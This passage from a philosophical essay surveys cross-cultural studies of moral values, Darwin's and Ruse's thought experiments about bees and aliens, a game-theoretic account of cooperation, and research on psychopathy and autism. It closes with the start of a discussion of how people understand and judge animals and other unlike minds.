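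Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each behaviour, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "split the difference" for fair division. The table gives the share of societies in which each method found the value:

| Value | Human readers, 60 societies | Computer, same 60 | Computer, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
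| Helping relatives | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (for the computer, also generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fair division | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect for property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

Most of the computer's figures are probably too high. When Alfano and colleagues tested it on paragraphs that people had already coded, it correctly flagged 110 of the 138 about helping relatives, but it also wrongly flagged 469 others. A paragraph can mention a brother, for example, without saying that anyone ought to help him.

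The human readers' results are better evidence, but the readers counted even a bare mention of "property rights" as approval. On average they found only 4.4 of the seven values in each society, perhaps because ethnographers didn't write about the rest. The categories are also broad. Taking revenge and forgiving someone who apologises both count as reciprocity, so a society that admires revenge and one that admires forgiveness could get the same score. The theory can also easily explain exceptions, since it allows people to condemn one form of cooperation when it interferes with another. Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk thief this way, arguing that admiration for boldness outweighed respect for property.

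They could not measure how strongly people held each value, but their impression was that societies differed in whether family or the group came first. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2022), in *Universalism*, measured something similar by asking 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide imaginary sums of money. Views on how to treat different kinds of relationship varied widely, both within and between countries. These are differences in degree, like the one between agents A and B in the first table.

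It is harder to tell whether the !Kung San of southern Africa differ from the Maasai of East Africa in degree or in kind. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer who wrote that the !Kung attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. The Maasai revere warriors. If the !Kung place no value on courage in battle, the two peoples differ in kind on that feature. But the !Kung may admire courage in someone who faces a lion or a dangerous illness, in which case both peoples value courage and disagree about where to show it. Whether a difference is one of degree or kind can depend on how broadly we describe the feature.

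Curry and colleagues conclude that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong." Their evidence does count against John Locke, who claimed in 1690 that almost every rule of virtue is scorned by some society. It also supports Hume's belief that people agree about morality, but not his explanation, which was that they share certain feelings. The psychologist Paul Bloom points out in a comment published with the paper that Curry and colleagues don't discuss the role of reason or emotion in producing the agreement. Samuel Clarke could have cited the same 961 observations as evidence that all these societies had learned the same truths through reason.

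### How much an accident excuses

Many psychologists assumed that people everywhere judge accidental harm less harshly than deliberate harm. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, with 322 people in ten societies. Two were Western (Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa in Ukraine), and the other eight were small societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners. Participants heard stories about a man who stole a bag, poisoned a well, struck someone or ate forbidden food. In some versions he acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others he acted by accident or had a motive not to do it. They rated how bad the act was, how much he should be punished and how it would affect his reputation.

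Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one step harsher on a five-point scale were five times as high when an act was intentional. For theft they were 20 times as high, and for eating forbidden food only 1.5 times. Intent had the largest effect in the two Western societies and no significant overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji.

People on Yasawa do care why someone acted, although this difference makes it look as if intention counts for nothing there. They accept fewer reasons as excuses than people in Los Angeles do. In other stories participants heard, one man struck another for various reasons. Participants in all ten societies, including Yasawa, judged him far more leniently if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in Los Angeles also made large allowances for insanity or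 an honest mistake, but people on Yasawa did not.

People in every society studied refused to excuse a man who struck a weak person in the belief that toughening him up was praiseworthy. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a weak belief in objective morality may be universal or nearly so. But the American students who allowed that a Pentar might be right were judging whether an opinion was correct, and people can refuse to excuse an act without having any view on whether the opinion behind it is correct.

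In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue that every society takes intentions into account in some situations and ignores them in others. They cite an experiment in which Yasawa Islanders condemned accidental harm more than North Americans did, but also responded more to a prompt to consider the character's thoughts. The prompt would not have had that effect if the islanders were indifferent to those thoughts. Astuti and Bloch (2015) report in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that people in Madagascar believe incest brings catastrophe even if the couple don't know they are related. Yet they distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose. American law also ignores intentions in some cases, such as when somebody's wild animal injures a visitor.

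Barrett and Saxe also suggest that people who rely on scarce water might consider it reckless to put anything in a well. If so, they may have judged the man who poisoned one by mistake harshly because of what they believe counts as reasonable care. People in Los Angeles would also have little sympathy for a careless person.

Hume's account also predicts that people will correct their moral judgments for distance. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found that people tended to judge a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away. So the correction seems incomplete, even though the need for it is common to very different societies.

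### Disagreements that facts don't explain

Moral opinions can differ widely between countries. In a survey of 25 countries, most Christians in Africa, Latin America and the United States called abortion morally wrong, compared with 7% in Germany and 13% in France (Deseret News, 2026). This disagreement may come only from different beliefs about the fetus, or from different weights given to the same considerations.

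Trolley problems reduce the first difficulty by stipulating the facts. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it towards one person or, in another version, pushes a large man off a bridge in front of it. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas. The pattern of preferences was the same in every country, though its strength varied considerably. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) found that both English and Chinese participants were more willing to flip the switch than to push someone off the bridge.

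Other studies have found more striking differences. Stich, Rose and Machery describe one in *Relativism & Experimental Philosophy* in which 83% of Tibetan Buddhist monks thought it permissible to push the man, while fewer than 15% of American laypeople agreed. Even this could be a difference in degree if the monks disliked the idea of pushing him but cared more about the five. Beliefs about rebirth may also have influenced the monks' answers.

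A better candidate for a difference in kind comes from a study of rural Tseltal-speaking Mayans in Mexico. They did not judge it worse to cause a harm than to let it happen, for example by failing to warn the victim, so they seemed to give the distinction no weight. However, Stich and colleagues also mention a much larger unpublished study that found little variation between cultures on this point. Many Western philosophers also deny that the distinction matters, and they have no trouble arguing about it with people who think it does.

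To find out whether two groups really accept different moral principles, a researcher has to rule out differences in their other beliefs. The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried to do this for *Hopi Ethics* (1954), based on interviews with Hopi people in Arizona. In his best-known example, Hopi children played roughly with captured birds tied to a string. The birds seldom lived long, and the adults didn't object. Brandt asked whether the Hopi thought that the birds felt no pain or would be rewarded after death for their suffering, but found no belief of this kind. Kaiping Peng and colleagues later asked Chinese and American participants about an innocent man whom the authorities could frame to prevent a deadly riot. The two groups judged the case differently, and the researchers, like Brandt, found no factual disagreement that explained why.

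Neither search could be exhaustive, and Peng's study is unpublished. Stich and colleagues conclude that experiments have not yet shown moral principles to vary between groups. They add that people with the same principles could reach different verdicts if they differ in emotional response, working memory or attention to intentions.

Even if both searches succeeded, the differences they found would be smaller than the kind the sentimentalist has to worry about. Peng's participants could easily differ only in how they weigh an injustice to one man against the deaths of many. The Hopi adults seem to have given a bird's pain no weight, at least when children were playing, but they objected to hurting people. The disagreement is therefore about whose pain matters, which is McNaughton's second blank. Brandt could have asked them what made a bird so different from a child.

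None of these studies describes a society with agent C's symmetry or agent D's reversed signs. Human societies differ mostly in how much weight they give each feature, and the few differences that may be in kind concern single features, so people from different societies still have plenty in common to argue from. But averages for whole societies can't rule out individuals who lack a response that nearly all their neighbours have.

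### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. If so, common descent may not be the only reason human beings resemble one another morally. Darwin thought social instincts were nearly always at work, while other urges were strong but temporary. He imagined a bird that abandons her chicks to migrate. When she arrives, the urge to travel is gone, and she would feel remorse if her mind were active enough to keep picturing the chicks dying in the cold.

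Darwin didn't think all such animals would have the same conscience. If people grew up in exactly the conditions of hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. Balguy had objected to Hutcheson that God could have given people the opposite instincts, and Darwin explained how different instincts could arise without anyone choosing them.

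The Irish writer Frances Power Cobbe objected to Darwin's account of conscience in *Darwinism in Morals* (1872). Like Clarke, she believed that moral truths hold for all rational beings. If Darwin was right, she thought, conscience was only a "provincial prejudice" of this planet, and better-informed people on Mars might laugh at it. She predicted that general acceptance of his theory would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind".

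The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick was less alarmed, because he was sure that a superior bee would aspire to "a milder solution of the population question". She might, for example, feed her brothers through the winter or raise fewer of them.

Darwin replied to both in the second edition of his book (1874). He told Sidgwick that many human societies had limited their numbers by killing baby girls, so he doubted that the bee's solution would be milder. He told Cobbe that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community, so they had not reversed social duty. He also hoped that few people's belief in virtue was as fragile as she feared.

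Sidgwick's reply holds only if something in the clever bee counts against killing her brothers. Without that, she might look for a quicker way to kill them instead of a milder solution. Sidgwick could say that reason would give her this, because he thought reason shows that one individual's good matters as much as another's. A sentimentalist would say that the bee needs some affection for her brothers. Darwin's evidence doesn't settle this either, because parents who killed a child in a famine may have hated doing it and would have welcomed any alternative.

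How different the bee is from us depends on what she would do if circumstances changed. Suppose a beekeeper leaves enough sugar to feed the whole hive until spring. If she kills her brothers only to save food for the others, she will spare them. She then shares our concern for the survival of the group, and we could have argued with her about the size of the food supply. If she still feels a sacred duty to kill them, she differs from us in kind, because she counts the fact that someone is her brother as a reason to kill him. Darwin's reply to Cobbe suggests a bee who would spare her brothers. But instincts can persist after they stop being useful, so his theory also allows for a bee who would still kill them.

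His reply also leaves part of Cobbe's objection unanswered. He was confident that people would stay virtuous after learning where conscience came from, but she also wanted to know why they should trust it. A rationalist could point out that the human ability to count also evolved, and nobody thinks arithmetic is true only for humans. But a bee that miscounts its enemies is likely to die, whereas one that kills its brothers may leave more offspring. Evolution therefore gives the rationalist a better reason to trust our counting than to prefer our conscience to the bee's.

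### Aliens with repugnant codes

The philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson went further than Darwin in "Moral Philosophy as Applied Science" (1986). They argued that human moral beliefs grow out of inherited tendencies that helped our ancestors reproduce. For example, people who grow up together seldom want to have sex with each other as adults, which supports the incest taboo. They suggested that an intelligent alien species with a different history might consider it highly moral to practise incest and cannibalism, kill one's parents, love darkness and decay, or eat one another's faeces. They concluded that moral principles exist only in the natures of particular species.

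Some of their examples don't support so strong a conclusion. Young termites of many species get the microbes they need to digest wood by eating what their nestmates excrete. If an intelligent termite called this a parent's duty, a human could be disgusted and still understand that the termite was looking after its young. Cockburn's version of rationalism already allowed for this, because it included different duties towards different creatures.

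Aliens that loved decay for its own sake would be a better example of a strange morality, since no fact about their digestion would explain why they valued it. But natural selection limits how strange moralities can be, even though it also makes strange ones possible, because a species that encouraged rot in its own food and children would probably not last long.

### What cooperation would teach any social species

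Curry and colleagues base their theory on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. In principle, it applies to any creatures that can help or harm one another.

Suppose two creatures meet repeatedly. At each meeting, either can help the other, losing *c* so that the other gains *b*. After each meeting, they meet again with probability *w*. Each helps for as long as the other has always helped.

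A creature that keeps helping gains *b* − *c* at every meeting, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) on average over the whole relationship. If it refuses to help today, it gains *b* today and nothing afterwards. Continuing to help is therefore at least as good as refusing when *w* is at least *c*/*b*. If help is worth 4 to the recipient and takes 1 from the helper, the creatures need at least a one-in-four chance of meeting again. The calculation is the same for humans, termites or Martians, and it doesn't require any of them to feel pity.

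Creatures that lived by this rule would have to recognise one another and remember who had helped. They would probably do better if they could also tell a partner who refused to help from one who tried and failed. If they could talk, they would have a use for words like "cheat", "debt" and "making amends". Even if they came from another planet, a human could complain to one of them about a broken agreement and expect it to understand. It could reply that it had already repaid the favour, and it would have a reason to reply if it wanted to keep dealing with the human.

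Bloom doubts that cooperation by itself would produce morality. He points out that rats and dogs cooperate, and treat non-cooperators differently, but presumably have no idea of right and wrong. He asks why people regard cooperation as a duty instead of just liking it, as they like ice cream. Two aliens could exchange favours for years by calculation alone, and either could stop dealing with the other for cheating without thinking it had been wronged. If a human complained of being cheated, they would understand the complaint as a warning about future business and might miss the accusation.

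Reciprocity isn't inevitable either. If everyone in a group refuses to help, a creature that starts helping loses *c* and gets nothing back, so a whole species could remain uncooperative. Worker bees do help one another, but mainly because they are relatives, so they don't need to keep track of favours. But close kinship doesn't guarantee kindness to every relative. A gene that leads a worker to drive out her brother can spread if the food he would have eaten keeps enough of her sisters alive. The same evolutionary theory that predicts family loyalty in humans can therefore account for Darwin's bees.

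Fair division also depends on what each party would get without an agreement. Suppose two parties can share 10 units if they agree, but otherwise one would get 6 and the other nothing. The standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, gives each party what it would have had anyway plus half of the remaining 4, so the stronger party gets 8 and the weaker gets 2. They would split the 10 units equally only if their alternatives were equally good. An alien might sincerely call the 8–2 split fair, and a human who objected would need some idea of fairness that didn't come from bargaining power.

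Much of human morality may have little to do with cooperation. Bloom's examples include how people treat the dead and what they think about sex. People are outraged when a man has sex with a pig, Bloom remarks, but not because the man is a poor cooperator. Two species could therefore agree about debts and promises but find each other's funerals or marriages pointless or revolting.

The most serious gap, as with Harman's implicit agreements, concerns beings that don't need us. If nothing we could do would benefit them, *b* is zero, and no number of future meetings would make helping us benefit them. Even if our help gave them a benefit of 0.5 and returning it meant a loss of 1, the probability of meeting again would have to be 2, which is impossible.

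Hume considered the same situation with human beings as the stronger party. In the *Enquiry*, he imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He says humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. If the positions were reversed, our safety would depend on whether the stronger beings felt something like humanity for us. They might, because feelings that evolve among partners can extend to others, as when people nurse an injured bird that will never help them in return. But the mathematics of cooperation gives us no reason to count on this, and even humans don't always extend such feelings, as the Hopi children's treatment of their birds shows.

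## What psychopathy and autism show about moral understanding

Philosophers looking for people whose psychology differs in kind from most people's usually discuss psychopathy, which they take to involve a lack of guilt and sympathy. Some compare it with autism, but the comparison needs care because the two have very little in common. Psychopathy is a label for a cluster of traits such as callousness, dishonesty and lack of remorse. Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and experience their surroundings, and its definition does not imply indifference to other people's welfare.

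### Blame as a message

The philosopher P. F. Strawson observed in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that someone who treads on your hand by accident can hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but that you resent only the contempt. He called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show us. Indignation on behalf of others and guilt about one's own conduct are also reactive attitudes.

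If somebody pushed the man on the train, the woman has no reason to resent him for standing on her foot, though she could still resent him for something else. But she may learn something about him that makes her stop seeing him as a suitable target for resentment, or at least for full resentment. The Open University's teaching notes on the essay give the examples of a child and an addict. She may then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train him. Strawson says we can fight or negotiate with such a person but cannot quarrel or reason with him.

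In "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987), the American philosopher Gary Watson tried to explain why people stop resenting someone in these cases. He argued that resentment is partly a way of communicating a demand for more regard, and that such a demand makes sense only if the other person can understand it. A toddler can't yet understand it, so there is little point in resenting a toddler. Moral address, the fourth level of moral communication, therefore depends on understanding, the second level.

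Watson saw that this could excuse the worst people. He discusses Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate the hamburgers they had bought for lunch. Harris seemed so unreachable by moral demands that Watson's account might exempt him, yet most people would say he clearly deserves blame. Whether the account exempts him depends on what "understand" means. If it means knowing what others demand and why, Harris probably understood, as Hume's malicious creature would. If it means accepting those demands, anyone wicked enough to reject them would be exempt from blame. Watson's account needs a meaning in between, such as being able to see another person's pain as a reason to stop, whether or not one does stop.

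De Mesel (2020), in *Addressed Blame and Hostility*, discusses a dilemma that Benjamin Bagley raised for this kind of blame. If an offender could come to appreciate the demand by reasoning soundly from what he already cares about, he has made a mistake in his thinking, and it is hard to see why anyone should be hostile to him. If he couldn't, addressing him is futile. It would be futile to address Harman's contented gangster, for example, because he has no motive that an argument for sparing Ortcutt could appeal to.

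### Whether psychopaths belong to the moral community

In a 2007 article on moral address, the philosopher David Shoemaker argued that members of the moral community must be able to respond to an appeal from someone they have hurt. When a woman tells a man standing on her foot "you're hurting me", she is asking him to consider what it is like for her, and Shoemaker thinks he needs some capacity for empathy to recognize this as a reason. A psychopath without that capacity might learn that people get angry when he stands on their feet, but he would be outside the moral community, whose members can hold one another to account.

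Watson himself reached a similar view in "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011). He thought that a psychopath's acts can be truly cruel and that we can condemn him for them, but that it makes no sense to hold him to a moral demand if he can't recognise that anyone has the standing to make one.

Matthew Talbert disagrees in "Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest" (2012), arguing that blame can be a form of protest, which can be appropriate even if the offender will never see the point of it. If a psychopath knows that he is hurting someone and decides that her pain is no reason to stop, he treats her with contempt. Resentment is a response to contempt, so she has grounds to resent him. She would not have those grounds if a falling branch caused the same injury, because a branch can't decide whether her pain matters.

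This is a good defence of the victim's anger, but it may not make the psychopath answerable to her. A protest can be aimed at bystanders or simply be a refusal to accept what happened, whereas moral address calls for an answer from the offender. Talbert could therefore be right about blame even if Watson and Shoemaker are right about address.

Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, also questions whether psychopaths show as much contempt as they seem to. He argues that someone who learned the rule against hurting people without appreciating what being hurt is like does not intend quite what an ordinary attacker intends. Similarly, a man who tears up a widow's only photograph of her husband, believing it to be scrap paper, may know that he shouldn't touch her things, but he doesn't mean to destroy a photograph. How far this excuses psychopaths depends on how little they understand, which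 psychologists have tried to measure.

### School rules and moral rules

The best-known experiment uses a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, the experimenter describes one child hitting another, or a child wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether the act would still be wrong if the head teacher allowed it or if it happened somewhere else. By the age of four, most children say hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine.

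James Blair (1995) gave a version of the test to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopathic offenders treated both sorts of rule alike. Neil Levy (2007) concluded that psychopaths see hurting people as no more wrong than double-parking, and that they may not be morally responsible at all. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett (2004) had drawn a similar conclusion. If they are right, psychopaths fail at the first level, because they don't distinguish a moral claim from any other rule.

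But as Levy later noted, the offenders tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, whoever permitted them. They treated school rules as if they were moral rules, the opposite of what his 2007 description would lead one to expect. Blair suspected that they were trying to seem reformed. If so, their answers reflected what they thought a psychologist wanted to hear and may have hidden what they understood.

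Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*. They tested 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and told them beforehand how many of the listed acts were moral wrongs, so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. IQ did, and so did some individual components of psychopathy, which means the result doesn't rule out a narrower deficit. But the study was much larger than Blair's, and its result makes it hard to maintain that psychopaths in general can't recognise a moral rule.

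The new method also has a weakness. An offender who is told how many acts on the list are moral wrongs can look for the acts that *other people* regard as moral wrongs. Hume's indifferent being could do that too. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in what they think society's standards are. A difference in personal standards is a moral disagreement, the third level of moral communication, and doesn't imply a failure to understand.

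It is also uncertain what the original test measures. Shoemaker cites an experiment by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which children no longer distinguished moral from conventional offences in the usual way when both seemed equally serious to them, although nobody would say they had no grasp of morality. And even if psychopaths think hurting people is merely against the rules, Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols ask why this isn't enough to blame them, since we also blame and punish people for breaking conventional rules.

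### What the larger reviews found

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants in total. The studies used two other kinds of test. In one, participants decided whether to sacrifice somebody to save several others, as in the trolley problem. In the other, they ranked the reasons for and against an act, such as a man stealing a drug to save his dying wife. Someone who ranked the risk of prison above the value of a life would score low on moral reasoning.

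People with more psychopathic traits gave slightly more unusual answers. The overall correlation was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so these traits accounted for about 2% of the variation in the answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests the true relationship may be even weaker.

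Even this small figure may exaggerate the deficit, because the researchers counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of atypical judgment. By that standard, the Tibetan monks who approved of pushing the man off the bridge would also count as having a moral deficit. But the data could also mask a severe deficit confined to a small number of people, because only about a quarter of the samples consisted of offenders. Most of the rest were students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires, and few of them would meet any clinical definition of psychopathy.

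Marshall and colleagues also looked at which considerations people say are relevant to their moral judgments. People with more psychopathic traits tended to report less concern about harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17), and somewhat less about purity and authority. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, had found that among 222 male offenders, those with higher psychopathy scores tended to give less support to fairness and to preventing harm, but no less to authority, group loyalty or purity. These look like differences in degree. An offender who cares less than most people about harm is more like agent B in the first table, who gives pain half the weight that agent A does, than agent C, who gives it none.

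The best evidence for a difference in kind concerns a single feature of moral judgment. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found in three studies that psychopathy impaired people's judgments about frightening others but had little effect on their judgments about injuring them. Earlier researchers had mostly asked about injury and could have missed this. A person with this impairment might accept that it is wrong to punch somebody but not see what is wrong with threatening them. He would still have plenty in common with the person he threatened, and she could begin her complaint with what they share.

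Rasmus Larsen and colleagues have questioned the view that psychopaths have no conscience. Their 2020 review covered research on offenders assessed with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, on which a clinician gives up to two points for each of 20 traits. They found that the research did not support the claim that people with high scores have a severely impaired moral psychology.

A later review by Larsen's group, summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster*, focused on empathy and covered 66 studies with 5,711 participants. Some studies measured empathy with direct questions, while others tested whether participants could tell what somebody was feeling from a face or a video. Of the 1,672 results, 1,490 showed no statistically significant relationship with psychopathy. The other 182 were significant, though chance alone would produce only about 84 if there were no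 real relationship. The reviewers suspect that researchers got many of the extra significant results by trying several analyses.

Counting results in this way gives little indication of the size of any difference, and the original studies reported their figures too incompletely for a proper meta-analysis. The tests are also limited, because a person can recognise terror in a photograph without sharing it, and can claim on a questionnaire to care when he doesn't. Even so, it would be rash to assume that someone with a high score on the checklist has no empathy.

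This makes psychopathy much less useful for testing Hume's claim than philosophers on either side had hoped. Those who thought that moral understanding requires feeling argued that psychopaths lack feeling and therefore fail to understand, but the evidence that they fail to understand is weak. Their opponents could reply that psychopaths lack feeling and still understand perfectly well, which would refute Hume if true, but the evidence that they lack feeling is also weak. If people with high psychopathy scores have roughly ordinary empathy and moral understanding, they are consistent with what Hume would have expected of people in general.

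The same problem affects the debate about internalism, the view that a person who recognises an obligation must have some motive to fulfil it. Adina Roskies introduced the phrase "walking counterexamples" for people who seem to make moral judgments without being moved by them, and psychopaths seem to fit it. Internalists reply that psychopaths use moral words only to report what others think. Victor Kumar takes the middle position that psychopaths partly grasp moral concepts and make "proto moral judgments". To decide between these views, a researcher would have to find people who demonstrably lack moral motivation. Wrongdoing alone doesn't show that someone lacks it, since people often act despite some reluctance.

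### Kennett on conscience without easy empathy

In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue against Hume and for Kant. She started from the view, common among psychologists at the time, that psychopathic and autistic people both have difficulty with empathy. But many autistic people are highly conscientious, and some go to great lengths to work out how they ought to treat others. She reasoned that this would be hard to explain if empathy were what makes someone a moral agent. She concluded that conscientious autistic people are moved by a concern to act on good reasons, which resembles the respect that Kant thought any finite rational being could feel.

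One of her examples is Temple Grandin, an American animal scientist who is autistic. Grandin has described predicting people's behaviour from a mental library of past experiences, because she could not follow many social signals intuitively. Someone like this might not notice the woman on the train wincing, which Darwall says could move a sympathetic passenger. But if she said, "You're standing on my foot", he might respond fully to the demand by moving immediately, apologising and taking more care on the next journey.

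The main weakness of Kennett's argument is that "empathy" can mean reading what other people feel or caring about it. An autistic person may have difficulty reading other people's feelings and still be very upset to learn that he has hurt someone. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children could distinguish moral from conventional rules, and he thought they responded to other people's distress. Later research by Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) suggests that autism itself may not reduce empathy. They measured brain activity while participants saw someone close to them receive a painful shock. Weaker responses were associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, which is more common among autistic people but far from universal. So a Humean can say that Kennett's conscientious agents have the sympathy that matters and lack only a quick way of finding out when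 to feel it.

Victoria McGeer gave a different reply in "Varieties of Moral Agency" (2008). She accepted that some autistic people's moral commitment may not come mainly from compassion, but doubted that it comes from reason alone. The people Kennett describes often strongly want order and rules that make sense. McGeer thinks this desire is itself a feeling that can support a moral life, alongside compassion and concern for one's place among other people. Kennett could answer that a passion for consistency is close to what Kant meant by respect for the law. Their disagreement would then be partly about whether to call such a concern reason or feeling.

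Kennett's examples still show that people who lack fast, intuitive empathy can recognise, understand and dispute moral claims, and answer for what they have done. Adam Smith's method of judging others by imagining how one would feel in their place can't be the only way to do any of these things. But the people she describes are concerned for others, so her examples don't show that a being without any such concern could do the same.

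### Misunderstanding in both directions

Damian Milton, an autistic British sociologist, thinks it is misleading to look for the source of misunderstanding only in autistic people. In 2012 he proposed the "double empathy problem", which he described as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors" (quoted in *The social self*). When an autistic and a non-autistic person talk, each may misread the other, but psychologists have tended to count only the autistic person's mistakes as a disorder. According to *Do you feel me*, Milton based the idea on his own experience, anecdotes and a limited amount of interview-style research, so it needed testing.

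Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, tested Milton's idea with a version of Chinese whispers. A researcher told a story to one participant, who retold it to a second, and so on along a chain of eight people. Some chains consisted only of autistic adults, some only of non-autistic adults, and some of both. The autistic chains kept about as many details as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost details significantly faster. People in mixed chains also reported less rapport with their partners. Milton's idea predicts these results, which are hard to explain if autistic people are simply poor communicators. But the study had only 72 participants in nine chains, so a few forgetful people in the mixed chains could have made a considerable difference.

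The researchers then repeated the experiment with over 300 participants at three universities, having registered their plans in advance. This time they found no significant difference in how well the three kinds of chain passed on information. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) describes autistic people's communication as different from that of non-autistic people but "just as successful". Mixed pairs again had lower rapport, according to Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025). People who knew whether their partner was autistic got on better than those who didn't.

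The larger study deserves more weight, and it contradicts the most striking result of the earlier one. Differences between partners don't seem to reduce how much of a story they pass on, though they may make the conversation less comfortable. Neither study supports the older view that autistic people are bad at passing on information. Other evidence fits Milton's idea only in part. *Do you feel me* reports a study in which non-autistic observers were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic people than of non-autistic people. Autistic observers were equally poor at reading the autistic faces, although they would have done better if mismatch were the only cause.

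Retelling a story is also much simpler than accusing someone or apologising. The experiments most directly test whether people can understand what others tell them, which is necessary for moral communication but not sufficient. The findings about rapport may matter more for moral address, because people judge remorse partly by tone of voice and facial expression. If an autistic man steps on a woman's foot and sincerely apologises in a flat voice, without looking at her, he may seem not to care. If she then decides that there is no point in reasoning with him, she takes Strawson's objective attitude towards someone who understood her complaint and was trying to answer it.

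## Understanding and judging animals, extraterrestrials and AI systems

If a woman hears no regret in an autistic man's apology, she can ask him what he meant. We can't ask a bat what it means, and an AI system that answers may only be repeating what people usually say. How much such a mind must have in common with ours depends on what we are trying to do, such as understand it or judge it.

### Four ways of dealing with an unlike mind

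A common cuckoo lays her egg in another bird's nest. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick, still blind and naked, heaves the other eggs over the side. A birdwatcher who sees this might do four things:

| Task | What the other mind needs | The cuckoo chick |
|---|---|---|
| Explain it | Causes or reasons that she can trace | She can: it pushes out whatever touches its back, and so gets all the food |
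| Evaluate it by human standards | Conduct or effects that those standards cover | She can call what it does horrible |
| Hold it answerable | The ability to grasp a demand and respond to it | She can't |
| Count its interests | Some way of faring well or badly | She can: it may be cold or hungry |

To explain the behavior of a creature that acts for reasons, the birdwatcher also needs something like the principle of charity. Some evaluations depend on getting the explanation right. To call the chick cruel, for example, she would have to think that it wanted the other birds to suffer, or at least knew that they might.

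The last two tasks correspond to two questions that *The Importance of Being Human* distinguishes: who can judge and who matters. The only dispute about Harman's Martians is whether they are answerable for their attacks. Everyone can agree that the attacks would be terrible, and we might even feel bad about injuring the Martians.

In the *Treatise*, Hume argues against moral rationalists by asking why people call incest criminal in humans but see nothing wicked in it among animals. A rationalist might say that animals lack the reason to discover that it is wrong. Hume replies that reason can only discover a wrong that is already there, so incest between animals would be just as wrong, though they couldn't know it. Kant could answer that only a being able to act on principles can violate one. That is a good answer about wrongdoing, but it leaves room for other kinds of evaluation, such as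 the birdwatcher's judgment of the chick, which isn't an accusation of breaking a rule.

### Nagel's bat

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel describes a limit on how far we can understand another creature. Most bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own shrieks. Nagel can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and spending the day upside down in an attic. But this tells him only what it would be like for *him* to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. He thinks humans can't imagine this, because our imagination draws on human experience. He also warns against concluding that there is nothing to know. Martians with very different senses might be unable to imagine our experiences, but they would be wrong to infer that we had none.

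Adam Smith's method of judging others by putting oneself in their place therefore works badly with bats. But we can make many judgments without it. Suppose a builder's drill gives off ultrasound beside a roost. A biologist can record that the bats stop feeding, lose weight and abandon their young, which is reason enough to ask the builder to stop. She would find it much harder to say whether an hour of the noise is worse for a bat than a migraine is for the builder, and some decisions depend on such comparisons.

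### Animals that feel but may not judge

In 1964, the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues reported an experiment with rhesus monkeys that had learned to pull chains for food. When one chain also gave another monkey an electric shock in plain view, most of them avoided that chain. One monkey stopped pulling for five days and another for twelve.

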